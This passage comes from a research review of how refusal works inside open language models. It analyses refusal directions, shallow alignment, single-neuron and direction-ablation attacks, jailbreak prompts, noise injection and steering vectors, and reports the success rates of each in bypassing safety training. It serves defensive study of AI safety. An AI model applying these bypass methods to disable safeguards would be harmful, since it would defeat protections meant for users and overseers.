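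Removing the directions shows clearer differences between them. In Gemma, removing the most effective direction computed from a single kind of refusal turned 14.1% of the model's correct refusals into answers, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. The corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5% for Llama 3, and 73.5% and 87.1% for Qwen. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so this result qualifies the account by Arditi and colleagues more than it refutes it. Averaging over many kinds of refusal probably cancels what is particular to each and leaves what they share. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation using a few features out of many possible ones. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, alongside many features tied to one topic or style.

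Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They required that adding a direction should increase refusals, and that removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found whole sets of such directions, which they call *cones*. A cone has N basis vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, and every combination

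r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0 and at least one above it

should also control refusal. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. The results got worse as dimensions were added, especially in small models, where more of the sampled directions had little effect.

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, later layers often contained less of the other. They therefore searched for directions that keep the same strength at every layer when the other is removed, and found several. Directions found later in the search worked less well individually, but removing four or more together from Gemma 2 2B worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal has separable parts, at least in that model. However, they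 trained every direction towards the same target answers, which came from interventions on the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

The extra dimensions seem to matter less outside English. Ifebi and colleagues fitted sets of five directions to activations in 18 languages. Only the main direction separated harmful from harmless requests across languages. The other four had average margins near or below zero outside English. The analysis recorded activations without changing them, so it shows where the signal is but not what causes refusal.

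A roughly one-dimensional refusal signal also appears in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout an answer instead of writing from left to right. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found one that worked in both English and Chinese but did not transfer reliably to Llama 3 8B.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ both in their harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. A difference in their mean activations could therefore reflect the harm in the request, the decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

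The activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model answered was still closer to other harmful requests. At the last marker before the answer, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request was closer to the harmless ones that the model accepted. The researchers computed a *harmfulness direction* at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the marker. The cosine between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

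Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues instead followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

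A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong questioned what this experiment measured, because answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to trigger words of refusal, and that its name describes what it does. The "No" could therefore come from an unchanged judgement of harm or from a push towards negative words. The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence because a push towards negative words can't explain it.

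The harmfulness signal often remains after a successful jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues tested a detector based on this signal on persuasion prompts that had already got past Qwen2's refusal. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

### The first few output tokens

Another account places the weakness at the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, compares safety-trained Gemma and Llama 2 models with their base versions, which have only learned to predict text. It concludes that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, a pattern known as *shallow alignment*. Given the same harmful opening, the trained model continues much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues use this to explain why optimised strings work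 and why an attacker who can write the start of the answer can often get the rest.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain how training could produce this pattern. A base model that sees the beginning of a refusal already tends to continue it. Training pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that token. If p is 0.1 for the first token of a refusal and 0.99 for a later one, the push is 90 times as strong for the first, so training mainly changes the opening.

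Their theorem assumes that p rises above 1 − ε at later positions and limits the gradient of the next-token probabilities to C√(2ε), where C is a constant. But the measured probabilities were only around 0.5, so ε would have to be about 0.5, which makes the limit roughly C and guarantees no reduction. Lyu and colleagues treat their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption, since ordinary language often has several good next words. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for real models.

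They also argue that depth is only part of the problem. When they inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal, the model could continue from the phrase and give a harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusing. They see the model's tendency to continue whatever text it has just produced as the more basic weakness. Safety training also does not have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe text much more strongly at tokens 20 to 100.

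### A single neuron

Some researchers trace refusal to individual neurons. A neuron here is one number inside an MLP, and its value determines how much of a fixed vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies identified sets of neurons involved in refusal. Kazemi and colleagues looked for a single such neuron in seven models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

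One study ranked neurons by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless prompts and by how much a small change in each would affect the probability of refusal. It then tested the top five in each model on 191 HarmBench requests and chose the neuron and fixed value that produced the most harmful answers. On the 100 held-out JailbreakBench requests, holding that one neuron at its chosen value gave an average success rate of 91.7%, compared with 93.1% for removing the whole refusal direction.

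Holding the neuron fixed lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 8.8 points on average and by 18.2 points in Llama 3.1 70B. A version that scaled the change to each prompt lowered them by only 0.6 points on average and still succeeded 90.4% of the time.

These results don't show that refusal is stored in one neuron. In Qwen3-32B, the neuron takes positive values on harmful prompts, and the single-neuron attack holds it at −80. This does more than switch the neuron off, because it adds a large fixed vector to the residual stream at every token. If that vector points away from the refusal direction, the attack is partly another way to steer along that direction. Measuring the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction would test this.

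The neuron findings fit the other accounts. In the safety-trained models, the neurons respond to harmful requests at the markers before the answer, where Arditi and colleagues found their direction. In the four Qwen3 models with public base versions, the neurons already responded to harmful text before safety training. Qi and colleagues likewise found that base models can continue a refusal once it has started. Safety training therefore seems to work more by connecting abilities a model already has than by creating new ones.

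A direction, a neuron and a first token can all be weak points in the same process. The model represents the harm in a request, a refusal signal builds up at the markers, the first token begins an apology, and the remaining tokens continue it. Disrupting any of these steps stops the refusal, so a successful attack on one step does not show that refusal is located there. The accounts still lead to different expectations about defenses. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening would address shallow alignment but would not necessarily help against someone who removes the refusal direction at every token.

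### What jailbreak prompts change inside the model

Arditi and colleagues tested one optimised string on Qwen 1.8B by running 128 harmful requests alone, with the string, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal signal was strong when the requests were run alone or with the random string, but the optimised string reduced it to about the level seen with harmless requests.

They then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. An attention head is one of the parallel units through which a layer brings in information from other tokens. These heads normally take information from the harmful instruction, but with the optimised string in place they took it mainly from the string and contributed much less to the refusal direction. This could explain how a meaningless string prevents a refusal, but the evidence comes from a single string and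 a small model. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such strings hardly changed the model's representation of harmfulness, which is consistent with the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found.

Other jailbreaks affect the harmfulness and refusal signals differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B during three kinds of successful attack. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Requests hidden in computer code lowered both signals. Requests reworded by an attacking model using the PAIR method lowered the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.

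In the PAIR result, the refusal signal was present but the model answered anyway, which suggests that the signal alone doesn't determine the outcome. One possible explanation is that the researchers measured the signal at layer 27 of 32 in Llama, where it may have less influence on the answer. They also measured the signals without changing them, so their results can't show which change caused the jailbreak to succeed.

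Both signals became strong again during the answers to the persona and PAIR prompts, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues measured each signal at the token where it peaked, so it may have been strong only briefly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides separate evidence that information about harmfulness remains available. It inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into a partly written answer. The activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer.

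The language of a prompt can weaken the signals that lead to refusal. Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold, where the model refuses when the component of its activation along the refusal direction is large enough. In Turkish, Hindi and similar languages, the harm signal remained, but the refusal component often fell below the threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, a classifier trained to read harm from the activations did little better than chance in the late layers, so the harm signal had largely broken down.

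### Forcing the answer into one letter

A prompt can suppress refusal without any attempt to deceive the model. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, both as written and as open questions with the options removed. The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. In the multiple-choice format, they chose the right letter about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on the rest.

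The multiple-choice format also changed the activations. For open questions that Llama usually refused, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layer 11 was about 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions with answer options, it was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. In the open format, the probability of a refusal word rose gradually from around layer 11. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while that of a refusal word stayed near zero.

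The instruction to reply with a single letter caused most of this. For questions that Llama usually refused but could answer correctly, the instruction cut the probability of a refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without asking for only a letter, left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. This looks like competing objectives. It also fits shallow alignment, since the letter takes the position where a refusal would begin.

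Switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters tests the mechanism. In Llama, this lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of a refusal word from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The letter heads therefore suppress refusal in Llama to some extent, but they account for only part of the effect, since the probability of a refusal word was 0.5 without the instruction. In Qwen, refusal did not return at all.

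### One weakness or overlapping effects

If prompts and activation perturbations exploit the same weakness, successful prompts should reduce the same signal that an attacker with access to the activations removes. The table shows the extent to which they do.

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Lowered | Chua and colleagues |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | Lowered | Active | Chua and colleagues |
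| Request hidden in code | Lowered | Lowered | Chua and colleagues |
| Optimised string | Little changed in earlier work | Lowered | Arditi and colleagues |
| Turkish, Hindi and similar languages | Readable | Often too weak | Ifebi and colleagues |
| Yoruba and Zulu | Close to unreadable in late layers | Too weak | Ifebi and colleagues |
| Forced letter | Not measured | Lowered | Epifantsev and colleagues |

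Most of these prompts weaken the refusal signal, so the overlap is real. The most direct link comes from Wollschläger and colleagues, who optimised strings both to lower the activation along one of their independent refusal directions and to get an agreeable answer. The strings succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction from the activations. A prompt can therefore have much the same effect as an activation edit, though ordinary jailbreaks may work differently because they aren't designed to lower a refusal direction.

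A lowered refusal signal also doesn't prove a shared cause. Any prompt that leads a model to answer will probably lower the signal, whatever went wrong earlier. Restoring the signal wouldn't prove a shared cause either, because adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests. A better test would restore the signal only to its level for the plain request, and check that the model still answers harmless requests in the same format.

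Current evidence suggests that prompts and activation perturbations have overlapping effects but exploit more than one weakness. Many of them interfere with the step from representing harm to refusing, which is easy to disrupt in the small open models that researchers have studied most. Some prompts also prevent the model from representing harm, while removing the refusal direction can leave that representation intact. These two failures can produce the same attack success rate, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that they need different repairs. Developers need to connect the harm signal to refusal if it is intact but unused, and they need more or better safety data if it is degraded.

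## What noise in the activations does to safety

Unlike removing a refusal direction, adding random noise doesn't require finding the direction first, so it tests whether refusal survives an untargeted disturbance. Three studies added noise to the activations of open models, and all three found more harmful output. The size of the increase varied widely, partly because one team's noise was at least eight times as strong as another's, and partly because the studies used different judges.

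### How noise enters a model and spreads

The experimenter chooses one or more layers and the tokens to disturb. When the model reaches a chosen layer, the software draws a vector of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scales it and adds it to the activation h. The remaining layers run as usual on the result.

Activations vary in size between layers and models, so the noise needs scaling to match. Liu and colleagues multiply it by the standard deviation of the activations and by a strength α. With α = 0.08, the noise is about 8% as large as the activation. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, have no strength setting. They draw a random vector δ and convert it to

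δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in a vector. The disturbed activation is h + δ′. A vector of d numbers has a squared length of d(μ² + σ²), and δ′ has the same mean and standard deviation as h, so the noise is exactly as long as the activation.

Gu and colleagues disturb one layer at a time, first at the end of the prompt and then before each new token of the answer. Liu and colleagues don't state which layers or tokens receive their noise, which makes their noise strengths harder to interpret.

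Later layers can amplify a disturbance or damp it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the activation at layer 2 of six models by a chosen angle, without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect. Researchers call this flat range an *activation plateau*, and it is more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same pattern as regions where the output hardly changes. Different kinds of prompt fall in different regions, and the boundaries get sharper with training and model size.

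The direction of a disturbance matters too. In Gemma 2 9B, rotating towards a direction for gender or wealth usually moved the later activation further than rotating towards a random direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mixed pairs of meaningful directions. If s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the angles that end the plateau along each direction alone, and φ sets the mixture, the sine s for the mixture fits

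(s · cos φ / s₁)^p + (s · sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

With p = 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either one alone. The measured p was about 2.3, so an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger to have the same effect (2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) = 1.05). For random directions, p was about 2. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models.

These experiments used ordinary text and did not measure refusal. If refusal behaves similarly, noise would have little effect below some threshold and would switch the model from refusing to answering above it. The threshold would be lowest for requests that the model only just refuses.

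The effect also builds up over an answer. Gu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities with and without noise using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence grew steadily from one token to the next, whichever layer they disturbed. Some of this growth would happen without any further noise, because once the two runs have produced different words, they are continuing different texts.

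### How small the disturbance is

Gu and colleagues describe their disturbances as minor. One way to check this is to compute the cosine between the original and the disturbed activation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to any given vector. If the noise is r times as long as the activation, Pythagoras' theorem gives the disturbed vector a length of √(1 + r²) times the original, and the cosine between the two is

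cos θ = 1 / √(1 + r²)

| Noise relative to activation | Cosine | Angle | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.997 | 5° | Liu and colleagues |
| 0.12 | 0.993 | 7° | Liu and colleagues, strongest setting |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 37° | – |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 45° | Gu and colleagues |

By this measure, the noise in Gu and colleagues' study is large. It turns the activation by 45 degrees, or slightly less if the activation's mean is far from zero, because the noise has the same mean.

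The noise in the study by Liu and colleagues looks small, but it may accumulate across layers. Suppose they added fresh noise at each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, the residual stream stayed about the same size, and no layer damped the noise. The combined noise would be √32 times as large as the noise at one layer. A strength of 0.08 would become 0.45, and 0.12 would become 0.68. At 0.68, the cosine between the original and noisy activations would be 0.83.

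*NoisyCoconut* (2026) added noise to models' hidden states and found that accuracy stayed within 2 to 5% of normal when the noise was 0.2 times as large as the activation. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a strength of only 0.12 lowered average accuracy by 16 points. The tests and models differ, but noise added once at one layer would probably not have lowered accuracy so much.

Noise can leave clear traces inside a model even when the text remains readable. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations at one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. All eight models they tested could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

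It isn't obvious why random noise should affect refusal in particular. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector's component along any one direction is typically 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the vector's length. Noise as long as the activation would therefore move it along the refusal direction by only about 1.6% of its length. Noise of that length also makes the activation longer, and because each layer rescales its input to a standard size, every existing component shrinks to 71% of its former size.

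In the multiple-choice experiments by Epifantsev and colleagues, the cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.115 for open questions that the model usually refused, and 0.03 for harmless prompts. Dilution would lower 0.115 to about 0.08, and the random part of the noise would add or subtract about 0.01, leaving the refusal signal well above the level for harmless prompts. Noise at one layer therefore seems unlikely to erase the signal directly. It more likely interferes with how later layers use the signal, and may do so again at each new token.

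### How much harmful output rises

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models and reports that harmful output rose by up to 27%. This could mean 27 percentage points or a relative increase of 27%. A model that gave harmful answers to 10% of requests would go to 37% in the first case and to 12.7% in the second, which would be a minor effect.

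Liu and colleagues give full rates, so their results don't have this problem. They tested Llama 3 8B on HarmBench's text requests, excluding those for copyrighted material. According to the HarmBench classifier, 10.7% of answers were harmful without noise and 25.7% with noise of strength 0.10. With about 300 requests, this rise of 15 points (141% in relative terms) is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 10.7% to 14.2% at the weakest setting could be random variation.

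Shahani and colleagues also found that deeper safety tuning gave no extra protection. Data from Liu and colleagues partly support this. After 100 more steps of safety training, Llama 3 8B gave fewer harmful answers both with and without noise, but noise of strength 0.10 still raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.4 points, compared with 15.0 before the extra training.

The highest rates come from Gu and colleagues, who tested 12 open models. They sent each model the first 100 AdvBench requests and repeated the test with noise at each layer, for a total of 43,200 answers. Without noise, instruction-tuned models such as Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had very low attack success rates. With noise at the single layer where it worked best, the rate for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B was 45%. It was 89% when a request counted as a success if noise at any layer produced a harmful answer.

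The any-layer rate is based on 28 tries per request, one for each layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, while the rate before noise is based on one. Models are inconsistent even without noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. A fair control for the 89% would be 28 tries per request without noise, which Gu and colleagues did not run.

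False alarms add up over repeated tries. The judge, the language model QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 answers. If it wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, independently at each of the 28 layers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have an any-layer rate of 43% (1 − 0.98²⁸). The errors are probably correlated across layers, which would lower this figure.

The best-layer rate is more informative, but it is also a maximum over many layers and depends on the random seed. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, three seeds gave best-layer rates of 42%, 56% and 65%. The any-layer rate varied less, from 92% to 98%.

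Noise in a typical layer makes answers unsafe much less often than noise in the most vulnerable layer. Gu and colleagues collected all 4,862 cases, across eight of the models, in which a second check by the judge found the original answer safe and the disturbed answer unsafe. Those models have 296 layers in total, which makes 29,600 combinations of request and layer, so about 16% met this test. This somewhat understates the effect of noise, because requests that a model already answered without noise could not count. Korznikov and colleagues, who steered with a fixed random vector instead of fresh noise, saw compliance rise from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

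### Random noise and aimed noise

Gu and colleagues use a *likelihood probe* to measure how far noise moves a model from its original answer. They take the answer y that the undisturbed model gave to a prompt x, and compute its negative log-likelihood:

L(x, y) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a refusal has three tokens, each with probability 0.9. The sum is 0.32. If noise lowers the first token's probability to 0.3, the sum rises to 1.41, even though the other two probabilities stay the same.

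The probe is easy to apply to any model because it needs no example of a harmful answer. But its value rises whenever the original answer becomes less likely, whether the model is about to comply or to write nonsense. Random noise raised the value on the models' original safe answers, as expected from noise of this size.

The second version of the attack chooses the direction of the noise using the gradient of the loss on a short text, which shows how each number in the activation affects the probability of that text. Gu and colleagues keep only the sign of each number in the gradient, scale the result the same way as the random noise, and add it to the activation. They tried this with a text that begins to comply and with one that refuses. The table gives the any-layer rate followed by the best-layer rate.

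| Model | Random noise | Gradient from a compliant text | Gradient from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 96% / 55% | 100% / 73% | 76% / 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 89% / 45% | 100% / 74% | 73% / 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 99% / 69% | 99% / 64% | 92% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 96% / 41% | 99% / 82% | 83% / 49% |

Aiming the perturbation made the biggest difference in the instruction-tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it doubled the best-layer rate from 41% to 82%, a larger gap than the variation between random seeds. The any-layer rates were already near 100% and could hardly rise. The base models have had no refusal training, so their high rates mostly reflect how rarely they refuse even without perturbation.

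The explanation for the gain is less certain. As printed, the formula adds the gradient of the loss. For a small step, this raises the loss and makes the target text less likely. The version with a compliant text should therefore push the model away from complying. The version with a refusal should push it away from refusing, but it did worse than random noise in seven of the eight comparisons. A sign error in the printed formula would explain both results. Alternatively, the noise may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect, since a gradient describes only small changes.

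Gu and colleagues also mapped how the likelihood changes as they add more of the aimed noise, the random noise or both, and found that it changes much more sharply along the aimed direction. This shows that the model is more sensitive to some directions than others, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found. But the map used 20 samples on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, so it can't show anything about refusal training.

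### Noise together with an optimised prompt

Gu and colleagues tested whether noise and jailbreak prompts reinforce each other by combining random noise with a gradient-optimised string of the kind that Zou and colleagues introduced. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the string alone succeeded on 14% of requests, and the combination on 93%. They conclude that noise makes later prompt attacks easier.

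The test has no column for noise alone, which had already reached 96% on this model in the main experiment. The joint test covered six models, and the table compares the four for which Gu and colleagues also tabulate results for noise alone, using any-layer rates. The third column of figures shows the rate expected from the combination if noise and string worked independently, so that the combination fails on a request only when both methods fail.

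| Model | String alone | Noise alone, main experiment | Expected if independent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 27% | 96% | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 37% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 38% | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14% | 96% | 97% | 93% |

In three of the four models, the combination did worse than noise alone. In the fourth, it beat the expected rate by three points, which is within the range of chance for 100 requests. When Gu and colleagues ran the main setting twice on the instruction-tuned Llama with the same random seed, the results were 96% and 92%, a difference of four points.

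The two experiments may not be fully comparable. The joint test used answers of only 20 tokens, and success rates under noise rise with answer length, so noise alone might have succeeded less often there. A joint effect is therefore possible, but these results don't demonstrate one and are consistent with noise causing nearly all the successes.

Noise could weaken an optimised string, because such strings rely on an exact sequence of tokens. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) use this as a defence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. They add random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and combine the results of several noisy versions as the model generates each token. Noise can therefore reduce safety on a plain request and improve it on one that contains an optimised string, depending on the size of the noise and whether the software averages over several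 noisy versions.

### When the judges disagree

Liu and colleagues scored every answer with three judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and a refusal-phrase matcher. They also measured general ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy over 11 standard tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.

| Noise strength α | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
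|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Up to a noise strength of 0.08, the three judges' rates of harmful answers differ by at most about five percentage points. At 0.12, their rates for the same answers are 23%, 63% and 56%. The HarmBench classifier labels slightly fewer answers harmful than at 0.10, while the other two judges label many more.

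The most likely reason is that the text is breaking down, since the phrase matcher counts gibberish as a success. Phrase matching can also fail on readable text. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model may apologise and then give the harmful content, or change the subject without any standard refusal.

The three judges gave very different results on broken text. Liu and colleagues quantised Qwen2 7B so heavily that its perplexity exceeded 3,000, which means that it could hardly predict ordinary text. The HarmBench classifier marked 0% of its answers as harmful, Llama Guard 3 marked 72% and the phrase matcher marked 100%. Llama Guard may have been reacting to the harmful request in the conversation, because the answers contained little to react to.

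For strong noise, the HarmBench classifier's figure is therefore the most credible of the three. If it is right, noise roughly doubles the share of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B, and the much larger increases at 0.12 come mostly from text that neither refuses nor helps. The classifier also makes errors, and nobody has measured its accuracy on partly garbled text, so the true rate could differ noticeably from 23%.

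Newer work is starting to separate unsafe answers from degenerate ones. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added noise to models' input vectors and put degenerate answers in their own category, although they still counted a request as broken if any of its repeated runs gave an unsafe answer. Gu and colleagues told their judge to treat nonsense as safe, which should also keep it from being counted as unsafe if the judge follows the instruction.

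### Whether safety fails before general ability

If noise removed refusals but left the model's other abilities intact, safety would be unusually fragile compared with the rest of the model. If those abilities declined along with refusals, noise would be making the model worse in general.

How well the results for Llama 3 8B support the first view depends on how one expresses them. With noise of strength 0.08, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 60.6%, while the share of harmful answers nearly doubled, from 10.7% to 20.3%. But the share of safe answers fell from 89.3% to 79.7%, a relative loss of 11%, which is about the same as the relative loss in accuracy.

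Accuracy also has a floor, because guessing gets some answers right. The ruined Qwen2 model still scored 31% on the same tests, which gives a rough estimate of that floor. Measured from the floor, Llama 3 8B lost 20% of its ability at a noise strength of 0.08 and 44% at 0.12. The loss of safe answers at 0.12 was 14% according to the HarmBench classifier, 49% according to the phrase matcher and 59% according to Llama Guard. Ability therefore declined faster than safety according to the HarmBench classifier, which is the most credible of the three judges.

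The results for the undamaged Qwen2 7B support the same conclusion. Noise of strength 0.10 lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 63.2%, but no judge recorded a rise of more than two percentage points in harmful answers. Without noise, the model already gave harmful answers to about 30% of the requests, so it may have had fewer fragile refusals to lose.

Other studies found that the models' abilities held up better. Shahani and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact while harmful output rose. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) concludes that the small errors from approximating activations can raise attack success without reducing usefulness, and that errors in early layers damage safety the most. In tests by the chip company Qualcomm, adding noise even raised the score of Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems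 from 78.1% to 81.3%, and two smaller models gained about six points each. The method appears to average over many noisy runs, so the gain may come from the averaging and is weak evidence of how noise affects a single answer.

Gu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the models' answers under noise but did not run general tests. In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity rose from 4.0 to 7.8, so the text became less predictable but did not collapse. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B are hard to use because the undisturbed model's own answers had a perplexity of 886, which is implausible given that a model normally assigns high probability to text it has just written. Noise scaled to the activation lowered this to 702, while unscaled noise raised it to more than 600,000.

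These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the amount of noise. Mild noise can leave reasoning scores almost unchanged and still make the model comply with a few borderline requests it would otherwise refuse. Strong noise stops the model from refusing, but also from writing a useful answer. The risk would then be greatest at intermediate levels, where the model refuses less often but can still give useful answers. The HarmBench classifier's peak at a noise strength of 0.10 is consistent with this, though the drop from 25.7% to 23.3% could be due to chance. *XBreaking* (2025), which injected noise into selected layers of small models, also found that lower levels of noise generally made the answers more harmful, because they weakened the model's restrictions without badly degrading the text.

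## When steering a model weakens its refusals

Like the noise experiments, steering adds a vector to a model's activations, but someone chooses the vector for a purpose. Developers usually steer models for harmless purposes, such as making them answer in a fixed format, changing their tone, shortening their answers or stopping them from refusing innocent questions. Three groups of researchers have found that such vectors can also make a model comply with harmful requests, but their explanations differ.

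### How developers make and apply a steering vector

The most common method compares examples that differ in one respect. In contrastive activation addition, a developer writes multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as flattering the user, and the other does not. The model processes each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end. The vector is the average difference between the activations at that letter:

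v = (1/N) · Σ [ h(pᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

Here pᵢ is one of N questions, yᵢ⁺ is the answer with the trait, yᵢ⁻ is the answer without it, and h is the activation at a chosen layer. Both runs contain the same question, so the subtraction mostly cancels the question's topic and leaves what distinguishes the answers. Any other regular difference between the answers also ends up in the vector.

Another source is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features. For an activation x, it computes

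z = TopK(W_e x), x̂ = W_d z

where W_e and W_d are learned matrices and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The list z has far more entries than x, but TopK sets all except the k largest to zero. Each entry is a feature, and many seem to match a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. The column of W_d that belongs to a feature is a direction in activation space, so a developer can use it as a steering vector for that concept.

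To apply a vector v, the software replaces the activation x with x + αv at one or more layers. The simplest choice is a fixed α. Korznikov and colleagues set it to c · μ, where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so c = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. α can also vary from token to token. One method for steering toward JSON, a data format, raises the activation's component along v to its average when the prompt asks for JSON. If that average is 8 and the current component is 5, the software adds 3.

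Steering takes few resources compared with retraining. A few hundred examples are enough to make a steering vector, and a developer can adjust the vector's strength or turn it off at any time.

### Random vectors and harmless features

Korznikov and colleagues steered open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In the February 2026 version of their paper, steering with random vectors raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. The first version, from September 2025, reported 2% to 27%.

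Weaker steering probably explains much of the difference. The first version's tests on all 100 requests used random vectors 1.5 to 2 times as long as the average activation, while the later version reports tests at 0.5 to 0.75 times that length. Adding a random vector twice as long as an activation turns the activation by about 63 degrees, compared with about 37 degrees for a vector 0.75 times as long.

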